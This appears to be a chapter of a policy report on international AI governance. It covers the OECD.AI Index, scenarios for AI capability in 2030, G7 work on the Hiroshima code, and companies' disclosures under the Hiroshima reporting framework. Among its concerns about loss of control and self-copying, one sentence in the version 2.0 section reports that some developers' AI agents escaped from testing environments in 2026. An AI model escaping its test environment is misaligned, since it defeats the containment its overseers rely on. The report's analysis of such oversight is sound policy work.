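The OECD (2026) published the newest of the three tools, the OECD.AI Index, in February 2026 to track how well governments are carrying out the Recommendation. It combines new metrics with existing data from the OECD's online AI policy observatory, whose database covers policies in almost 70 countries. The Index follows the five recommendations to governments: research and development; data and infrastructure; regulation and testbeds; skills; and international cooperation.

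Scores on any index of this type depend on how its makers weight the parts, and a country can raise its score by publishing strategies that change little. The OECD is also in an awkward position because the countries it grades fund and govern it. That problem isn't fatal, since the OECD has long published school rankings that have embarrassed plenty of member governments. Still, the Index measures whether countries follow the OECD's advice, so a high score is little evidence that the advice was good.

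### Four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues set out to describe how far AI could advance by 2030. They reviewed the literature and interviewed nine researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio. They built scenarios using standard foresight methods and extended existing trends as a check. The Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues revised them in response. Their evidence stops at October 2025.

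The trend they extended comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task an AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. The length of software engineering task that AI completes half the time had been doubling about every seven months. Hobbs and colleagues made a different assumption about that doubling in each scenario.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software task completed half the time, mid-2030 | Capability levels in 2030 | Historical parallel |
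|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 2 to 3 | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 2 to 4 | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | 3 to 4 | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | 4 to 5 | Falling cost of DNA sequencing |

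The key uncertainties are mostly about inputs and whether training methods generalise. Larger training runs might stop yielding worthwhile gains, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had already disappointed some observers. Training models to reason works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, so the gains might not spread to messier work. But developers had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and estimates suggested that by 2030 they could carry out training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Such a run might need six gigawatts of power, almost a third of what all US data centres were then using.

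The interviewees mostly expected an outcome between "slows" and "continues", but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was possible. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios, and assigned no probabilities.

This is an honest summary of what the experts thought, and it discourages ministers from planning for a single future. But it does little to help them decide how much to spend on each possible future. The range from "no better than today" to "better than humans at nearly everything" excludes very little. The numbers are also less certain than the table suggests. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", and calculate that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, or in 2034 if only 3% faster.

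Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, or 730 hours of uninterrupted work, which would take someone on a forty-hour week about 18 weeks. The "24 days" in the third scenario is likewise more than three months of ordinary work. The text also gives GPT-5's task length as 217 minutes, an error the reviewers missed. METR's figure is 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the paper's table correctly lists 137 minutes, so the projections aren't affected.

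### How the scenarios have held up

The stalled scenario, which put AI at four-hour software tasks in 2030, was out of date before the OECD published it. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, reached about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR added the model to its results on 19 December 2025, and the paper by Hobbs and colleagues came out on 3 February 2026. Drafting, expert comment and government review take months, which is a serious handicap when the length of the software tasks AI can complete can double in seven months.

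Later measurements suggest the same. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The timing suggests that the model scored near or beyond that limit. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, they would not have reached 16 hours until spring 2027. If the model did score that high, progress in this area has been faster than in the "continues" scenario, and AI will probably soon reach the two-day figure that the "slows" scenario gives for 2030.

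There are good reasons to be cautious about this. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the new figures aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set as "nearly saturated", which leaves few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

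AI may be improving faster in some other areas than in software. Hobbs and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 2.9 months in competition mathematics, compared with every seven months in software engineering. They also reported that AI solved 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

It is still unclear how capable AI will be in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues pointed out that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, and nothing since has ruled that out. METR's tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence about robots, where the interviewees expected slower progress. But AI did not plateau at 2025 levels, so a government using the paper in late 2026 should drop that scenario or start the plateau at a higher level.

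The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page credits the paper with contributing to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. That report's writers had advised Hobbs and colleagues on their draft, and its chair, Bengio, was one of the nine people interviewed for the paper. The two publications therefore partly reflect the same people's views, so their agreement about the future of AI is weaker confirmation than it looks.

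## What do the G7's working groups on AI do?

The G7's working groups on AI consist mainly of officials who negotiate for their governments, and the OECD does much of the technical work. The groups' best-known product is the voluntary code of conduct that came out of the Hiroshima Process in 2023. In 2026, American restrictions on the strongest models and a run of warnings about AI safety led the G7's leaders to take up the subject themselves. The seven governments now broadly agree on the main risks, but they have not agreed on any new body to assess them or on what should happen when an assessment turns out badly.

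### How the G7 works without staff

The country that holds the presidency chairs the meetings and proposes the topics. Most of the work on AI takes place in the Digital and Technology Working Group, where officials from the member governments and the EU negotiate. A year's work goes roughly like this:

1. The presidency proposes something to produce. In March 2024 Italy proposed a report on what helps and hinders small companies in adopting AI, and the other governments backed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.
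2. A department of the presidency's own government runs the working group. In 2024 that was Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, as IEU Monitoring (2024) records.
3. An outside organisation does most of the analysis. The G7 (2025) ministers' declaration from Montréal describes the OECD as a "knowledge partner", and in their Verona and Trento declaration of March 2024 the ministers thanked two UN bodies in the same role. One of these, UNESCO, wrote a toolkit on AI in the public sector with the OECD for the Italian presidency.
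4. Ministers meet, usually for a day or two, and adopt a text by consensus.

The G7's AI agenda changes with the presidency. Japan concentrated on generative AI in 2023, and Italy on government services and small firms in 2024. Under France, the ministers' meeting of 29 May 2026 spent much of its time on protecting children online, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. The ministers also approved another tool to help small firms adopt AI, again made with the OECD. A theme is more likely to continue under a new presidency when the OECD is already working on it.

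Outsiders can lobby the groups but have no seat in them. The day before the May meeting, the G7 countries' tech industry associations presented a joint statement for the ministers, according to Bitkom's *Joint Declaration TECH7 2026* (2026). The countries' national science academies also send joint statements in most years. Nobody has to reply to these submissions in writing, whereas IPCC authors must reply to their reviewers.

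### The Hiroshima Process

G7 digital ministers took up generative AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. They wanted a quick review of its opportunities and problems and planned to get it through the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, according to slides from Japan's Cabinet Office. At their Hiroshima summit in May, G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process.

Officials negotiated the texts in the working group, with Japan as chair, while the OECD secretariat wrote the background report. On 7 September the ministers met online for an hour, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023). They took a list of shared priorities from the OECD report, including transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They also approved an outline of principles as the basis for a code. G7 leaders published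 the finished principles and code on 30 October, less than six months after the summit.

The OECD based its report partly on a questionnaire to the G7 governments, so the list of priorities partly reflects what officials were already worried about and is weaker evidence of which risks were largest.

The code also draws on voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven American AI companies in July 2023. Several of the code's actions repeat these commitments almost word for word, including the promise to report a system's capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The companies that the code addresses had therefore accepted much of it before the G7 finished negotiating.

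The code contains eleven actions. Its wording leaves a lot to the developer:

| | What developers should do | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release | Which test result should stop a release |
| 2 | Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | How quickly to fix them |
| 3 | Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Which releases are "significant" enough to need a report |
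| 4 | Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers | What counts as an incident |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Which attackers to prepare for |
| 7 | Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks | When this is "technically feasible" |
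| 8 | Give priority to research on reducing risks | How much to spend |
| 9 | Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease | How anyone would check |
| 10 | Support international technical standards | Which standards to follow |
| 11 | Control the data that goes into models, and protect personal data and intellectual property | Whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission |

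The code covers "advanced AI systems", which it describes as the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems, but it gives no threshold. It sets no deadlines or penalties and lets each country apply the actions in its own way. This helped the governments agree, since the EU was finishing a binding AI Act at the time while Japan and the United States preferred voluntary measures.

Under the code's first action, developers should consider whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself. Some critics considered self-copying science fiction in 2023, but governments now discuss it as a security problem.

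The G7 postponed accountability measures, but its leaders promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD. These tools became the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which companies publicly describe how they apply the code.

By August 2026, the Process's Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the spirit of the Process, included 69 countries and the EU, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). This gives the code some legitimacy among governments that had no part in writing it. But joining requires very little of a government, so membership is weak evidence that a government uses the code.

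### The Evian summit and the American models

At their Paris meeting in May, G7 ministers built on the Hiroshima Process (G7, 2026). On AI safety, they agreed to further discuss a mutual understanding of risk-assessment frameworks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models so far. The following Saturday it announced that it was closing access to them because the US government had demanded that no foreigners use them, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The government cited national security. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

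When the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, the six governments other than the United States were unsure whether their companies and agencies could use the best American models. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access, for instance to strengthen their cyber defences. According to Japan Today, President Macron argued that broader access was in America's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that could be switched off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) describes AI companies calling for global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shaped those rules.

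In their joint statement, the leaders promised to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. G7 leaders rarely ask their own officials for new analysis on AI, as they did here. The choice of people made sense because a flaw that a model finds in widely used banking software is a problem for central banks as much as for digital ministries.

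However, the officials were to assess models that most of their governments might not be able to use. An Italian or Canadian regulator who cannot run a model has to rely on the developer's account or on what American officials choose to share. Economists can still estimate effects on jobs without using the model, but judging cyber risk depends much more on testing it.

The heads of AI companies were more prominent in Evian than independent scientists. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the leaders for a working lunch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the governments to make the rules: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". The advice is sound, though Altman's own company would have to follow those rules.

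### Canada's technology stability board

By September the pressure had shifted from access to safety. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries, led by Finland, called for stronger human control of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France didn't sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, as Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

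The next day Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about creating an international "technology stability board". It would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries. Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former chair of the Financial Stability Board, had said a week earlier that a similar body would make sense for technology.

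The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis, to replace a weaker forum that the G7 had founded a decade earlier. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, plus international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. They look for weak points in the world's financial system, coordinate the committees that write financial standards, and review how well each country applies those standards. A small secretariat in Basel supports them. The board's decisions aren't legally binding, and it leaves bank inspections to national supervisors.

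The most important difference between Solomon's proposal and the Financial Stability Board is that the proposal involves evaluating particular AI models before release, which is closer to what a bank supervisor or a medicines regulator does. A close copy of the Board would compare how countries oversee AI developers and put pressure on those that lag behind. It would need strong national authorities, and few countries have a body with the legal power to inspect an AI model before release. A board that ran the tests itself would need its own technical staff, a lot of computing power and access to unreleased models. The American order in June showed how quickly a government can cut off that access.

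The G7 countries had a forum for financial stability before 2008, but governments strengthened it and brought in the large emerging economies only after the financial crisis. It is now the Financial Stability Board, and China is a member. A technology board confined to the G7 would leave out China, which makes the strongest AI models outside the United States.

The idea of a stability board had made little visible progress by early December. 春夏冬's detailed account of the outcome of the G7 ministers' October discussion on coordination mentions a possible high-level group but no stability board. In November, Canada signed a declaration in Paris that goes no further than exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information would help.

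### The October chair's statement

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. France hosted, and the OECD was the only international organisation in the discussion of AI security. The ministers also discussed protecting young people online, and Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and Korea joined them for that discussion.

Jiji Press reported that the ministers had agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. They also discussed how to share information and respond quickly to cyberattacks that involve advanced AI. The Japanese government's translation of the outcome, which 春夏冬 summarises, is more tentative than Jiji's report. The outcome is a chair's statement, which the presidency issues to report a discussion, and it carries less weight than the declaration all the ministers adopted in May.

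The statement covers the risk that a model's unintended behaviour could cause cybersecurity problems or lead to people losing control of it, and the risk that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed steps developers could take at every stage, including before release. These steps are close to the first action of the 2023 code, so the substance had changed little in three years.

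The ministers saw a need to coordinate efforts to understand risks and share information about incidents. For the technical work, which was to be voluntary, they looked to the Network of government AI institutes, the international and European standards bodies, the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, and the Hiroshima reporting framework.

A footnote lists four G7 channels that already deal with the subject:

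- the Digital and Technology Working Group;
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies;
- the Cyber Expert Group, whose members come from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, and which belongs to the finance ministers' track;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which is part of the foreign ministers' track and takes its name from the Japanese venue of the 2016 summit.

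Under this division, if a new model found serious flaws in payment software and a hostile state began to use them, all four groups would have a reason to act, but none would have authority over the others. The ministers therefore considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the tracks, including during a serious and fast-moving incident, but did not decide to create one. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would also have to settle which of several ministries would represent it.

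For the other half of the agenda, France proposed a more ambitious step, an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks that young people face online. The governments plan further talks on launching it. For frontier AI, the ministers preferred to use existing bodies, and the October statement names several that already do technical work. This avoids duplication but makes the G7 dependent on the pace of organisations it does not control.

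### The Paris declaration

On 9 November Macron held a wider meeting at the Élysée Palace, partly by video, with about 50 participants from governments, AI companies and research. It ended with a declaration that did not have to follow the G7's consensus rule. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the English text, which has three main commitments.

The signatories' first promise was to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and set up a shared public repository. This could give the bodies that assess AI some of the evidence they now lack. But the declaration gives no host or date for the repository, and it is unclear who decides which findings are sensitive.

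The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate". They also agreed to build in ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. The 2023 code has no action on shutdown. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage.

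Under the third, companies and governments would share information about serious incidents and early warning signs, and governments would offer whistleblowers safe and confidential channels.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks force (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories agreed on no shared limit to risk, so a company could meet most of the commitments and still release a model that others consider too dangerous.

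Canada and France were the only G7 countries among the first signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as did four research and civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

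The list of signatories has since become unclear. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Japan's inclusion is almost certainly a mistake. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters on 10 November that Japan had decided not to sign because nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage, according to Sada El-Balad. The British case is less clear, because the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Andy Burnham's part in the call and offers the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute but doesn't mention a signature. Canada and France are therefore the only G7 members whose signatures are certain, although the declaration remains open to others.

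The French and Dutch versions of the declaration include "verification" among the matters on which the participants saw an urgent need for results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. The difference may only reflect an earlier draft, but it suggests that the hosts put the declaration together quickly.

France gained support for its position by going outside the G7. The October statement gave it as the French presidency's own view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are inherently global. Three weeks later, France and five other governments signed the Paris declaration, which contained nearly the same sentence.

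Although Japan refused, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that loss of control over AI was a new security challenge, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). She wants countries to make better use of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started, and plans to host an AI summit soon.

### Where the expertise comes from

Most of these groups coordinate officials who get their knowledge elsewhere. In 2023 the Hiroshima Process used analysis from the OECD and took much of its wording from the White House's deal with companies. In 2026 the ministers looked to the Network, the standards bodies and the OECD. No G7 group publishes a regular review of the evidence on AI, and the digital working group has no scientists of its own to write one.

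The cybersecurity groups are a partial exception, because many of their members do technical work in their own countries. G7 cybersecurity agencies have produced guidance on the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of a system's components. Buyers can use this list to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The financial Cyber Expert Group has been less specific. In its 2025 statement on AI, it encourages governments to monitor developments, work with companies and universities, and deal with emerging cyber risks (HM Treasury, 2025).

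It would be unfair to judge the G7 by the IPCC's standards. Its officials write national policy, so they can act on the findings they receive, and they can agree on a text within months. They can also draw on the best expertise from any source. But they can add little credibility to the science they use, and G7 texts do not show how strong the evidence is for each statement.

The G7 is most useful for problems that better science would not solve, such as deciding who may use a powerful model and whom to call when one causes an emergency. In 2026 it identified both problems and suggested a trusted partners scheme for the first and a high-level group for the second. The United States takes over the presidency in January 2027 and will then have the most say over whether either idea stays on the agenda.

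## What do companies reveal under the Hiroshima reporting framework?

The G7's 2023 code of conduct left developers to decide how to apply it, and the Hiroshima reporting framework lets outsiders read what they decided. The framework is in effect an experiment in collecting expert evidence by questionnaire. The people who know most about how companies manage AI risks work for those companies, so the OECD asks them and publishes whatever they write.

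So far, the answers give a fair picture of the policies and procedures that companies say they have, but contain very little about whether any of these work. Several of the most important developers have never answered.

### How the questionnaire works

G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor the code in March 2024. The OECD wrote a draft with experts from companies, universities and civil society, then tested it from 9 July to 6 September with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The testers included global technology companies, start-ups, and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing, which stand to gain if there is more to comply with. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

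The first version had 39 questions under seven themes, which together cover all eleven actions in the code. Most questions were open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. The table gives one shortened question from each theme of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Theme | Actions in the code | Example of what the OECD asked |
|---|---|---|
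| Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How do you define and classify risks? |
| Managing risks and securing information | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How do you protect unreleased models from theft? |
| Transparency about advanced systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you publish your systems' capabilities and limitations? |
| Governance and incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you share information about incidents, and do you do so publicly? |
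| Labelling AI-generated content | 7, 10 | Do you use watermarks or similar methods? |
| Research on safety and social risks | 1, 7, 8 | How do you invest in safety research? |
| Wider human interests | 9 | Which of your projects support the UN's development goals? |

Reporting is voluntary and open to organisations based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership, or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. Each organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD secretariat then checks that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The secretariat doesn't assess the substance of the answers or treat a listing as an endorsement or a certificate of compliance.

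The OECD can remove an organisation that contradicts its report through its actions or knowingly gives false information. But the OECD isn't checking for this, so someone else would have to discover it first.

Respondents also know that customers and regulators may read their answers, and a company trying to reassure a regulator will choose different facts from one trying to win a contract. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) summarises interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations, which identified five audiences that shaped what companies wrote, including international bodies and policymakers.

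### The first round

The OECD had received 19 reports by the end of April 2025 and 25 by the end of the year. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 24 because they stopped counting in late November, before the Indian technology company Infosys reported on 29 December.

Of those 24, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. One was Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. The length of a report is a poor guide to how powerful an organisation's AI is. Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages and Anthropic's to 10, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, while MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22.

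The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, published in September 2025, sets out ten findings from the 20 reports the OECD had by then. Some later OECD pages say the analysis covered all 25 reports, which can't be right because five of them arrived after it was published. Most organisations said they told users when AI was involved. Many said they used red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and AI tools that help with the testing. Reported practices also included secure test environments, gradual release and encryption.

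Companies' practices differed mainly by company size and type of customer. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents describing their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated content were mostly pilot projects at larger firms. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards.

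These findings cover only 20 companies that volunteered to report, so they are a poor guide to the industry as a whole. They also don't isolate the effect of the G7 code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, noted that the companies strongly emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of what they reported may be preparation for EU law that they would have done without the G7 code.

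Comparing the reports was even harder. Bogen and colleagues found that thirteen of the 24 organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, who put AI into use. If two organisations both report red teaming, one may have spent months attacking a frontier model and the other an afternoon testing a customer-service chatbot.

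Some participants told the OECD that writing their reports had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is plausible and may be the framework's most practical benefit so far, but the evidence comes only from organisations that chose to complete a report.

### One answer, read closely

The OECD asked whether organisations share information about AI incidents with others, and whether they report incidents publicly. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to a section of the company's website called the Transparency Hub. The company adds that it is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and has signed an agreement there "designed to facilitate information-sharing" about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in what frontier models can do.

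Readers can conclude that the agreement exists because Anthropic publicly attested to it and the other companies in the Forum could contradict a false claim. Officials who want to know more also learn whom to ask.

But the answer does not show whether Anthropic has ever shared an incident under the agreement, how quickly it would do so, or whether any government would hear about it. Anyone who doesn't follow the reference to the website is also left without an answer about public reporting. The answer would still pass the secretariat's check, because the question has been answered.

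Most of Anthropic's other answers only point to the Hub. When the OECD asked how Anthropic classifies risks, the company just named the section to look in. A company can edit its website at any time, so someone reading the report in 2027 may not be able to tell what Anthropic was saying in April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a fuller answer to the same question, one that is easier to hold a company to. OpenAI described how it scores models by capability and by the risk that remains after safeguards, and said that a "High" capability score makes safeguards compulsory.

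The reports differ in how much evidence a reader can find and date within the framework itself. They do not show that OpenAI manages risks better than Anthropic, or that Microsoft, with its 60-page report, does better than either. Anthropic's website may contain more detail than any of the reports.

### What the critics found in the reports

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies usually didn't separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting, and they described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let an outsider judge the results.

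This was partly because of how the questions were worded. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining how it does X. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some well-staffed developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller organisations, because they relied on documents they had published elsewhere.

The survey is the weakest part of the study. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so their finding that about half knew of the framework, but not in detail, probably overstates how well known it is. The study also has conflicts of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study. One co-author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. If these ties had any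 influence, they probably made the criticism milder. Readers can check the criticism against the submitted reports, which are public.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, on the margins of the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. According to the OECD (2026), organisations from seven countries had tried it out beforehand. Several of the changes were ones that participants had requested after the first round:

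- Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI, and each question is marked for the roles it suits.
- Many questions begin with boxes to tick, followed by space for an explanation, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice.
- Small firms can leave out stages of an AI system's life that don't apply to them, and the online form is simpler.
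- New questions deal with AI agents. The OECD asks how organisations identify the risks of agents that act autonomously or interact with one another, and which controls they use, such as limits on an agent's tools or human approval for sensitive actions.

The new form also has a question on whether a government AI institute took part in testing. This is one of the more useful additions because the institute could confirm or deny the answer.

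Tick-boxes make the reports easier to compare, but they also make reassuring answers easier to give. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, organisations can tick a box for "isolated and secure test environments". Any of the developers whose agents escaped from testing in 2026 could have ticked it in good faith shortly before the escape.

### What 31 organisations reported in 2026

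The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026. It published a first look at them, *Inside AI risk management*, on 23 November, and a second post with figures on agents, *Governing agentic AI*, on 1 December.

| What organisations reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 | 84% |
| They have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents' abilities | 20 of 26 | 77% |
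| They explain how their risk management covers agents throughout a system's life | 16 of 26 | 62% |
| They assess the whole system around an agent, as well as the model | 8 of 26 | 31% |

The last row matters most because an agent's danger depends heavily on what it can reach. A model that can only read documents is much safer than the same model with access to a company's payment system. Assessing the whole system means looking at the agent's tools, data and memory, and at the other software it connects to. One organisation with fewer than ten employees also does this, checking what each AI tool "could do without human action".

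The 31% is the share of organisations that described assessing whole systems (eight of 26). The true share among these 26 could be higher if others do so but didn't mention it, or lower if some of the eight exaggerated.

The remaining 23%, six organisations that build or deploy agents, reported no specific way of identifying the risks that agents bring. Some may have overlooked the question. But companies have good reason to look careful in a public report and rarely understate their precautions, so what they omit is better evidence of their practices than what they claim.

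The difference between the 2025 and 2026 reports is not good evidence of an industry trend, because the respondents changed. About 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, and 15 were new. Nine of the 31 organisations in 2026 were French, up from none the year before, and France held the G7 presidency that year. Japanese organisations were the largest group in 2025, and Japan had started the Hiroshima Process. Participation seems to depend on which government asks for it.

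### Who did not report

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and is independent of the OECD, rates nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of these, Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the OECD in both rounds, and Google apparently did too. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not report in either round.

The last three are Chinese. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership and has not adhered to the OECD's recommendation, so organisations based there can't take part. Bogen and colleagues found that the same rule excludes organisations from 13 countries in the Hiroshima Process's own Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

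Neither Meta nor xAI was among the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to complete the new version of the framework. Mistral did pledge, but the OECD's list of reports still did not include its report at the end of November. The list also lacked the new reports that Amazon and SoftBank had promised, although both had reported in 2025. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had reported by that date. The earlier deadline was 1 September, but the OECD will include reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

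Several of the absent companies release models that anyone can download and modify. Developers have much less control over such models after release, so these companies' answers about monitoring misuse would have been especially interesting.

### Reporting without naming a risk

An organisation can complete the questionnaire without naming any risk that its own AI poses. In version 2.0, it can tick a box to say it has a classification of risks without listing them. The OECD also asks how an organisation decides when a severe risk becomes unreasonable. The organisation "may also describe" examples of situations in which its own systems could pose such a risk, but this is optional.

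Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated*, call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified" and want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one. They studied companies' public documents in general, such as annual reports, so their evidence bears on the framework only indirectly, though it suggests what companies leave out when they aren't asked for it.

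One study covered the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. It collected 539 documents and recorded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first classification and people checked it. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62%, give or take 8 percentage points. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they aren't listed companies. Both publish a good deal about misalignment, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to what they disclose.

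Saeri and colleagues point to climate reporting as a model. It moved from inconsistent voluntary disclosures to a common framework and then to legal requirements. They cite research finding that when the UK made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. That is encouraging, but the cut came after reporting became compulsory. Emissions are also measured in tonnes, while AI risk has no comparable unit, so even a compulsory report on it would be harder to check.

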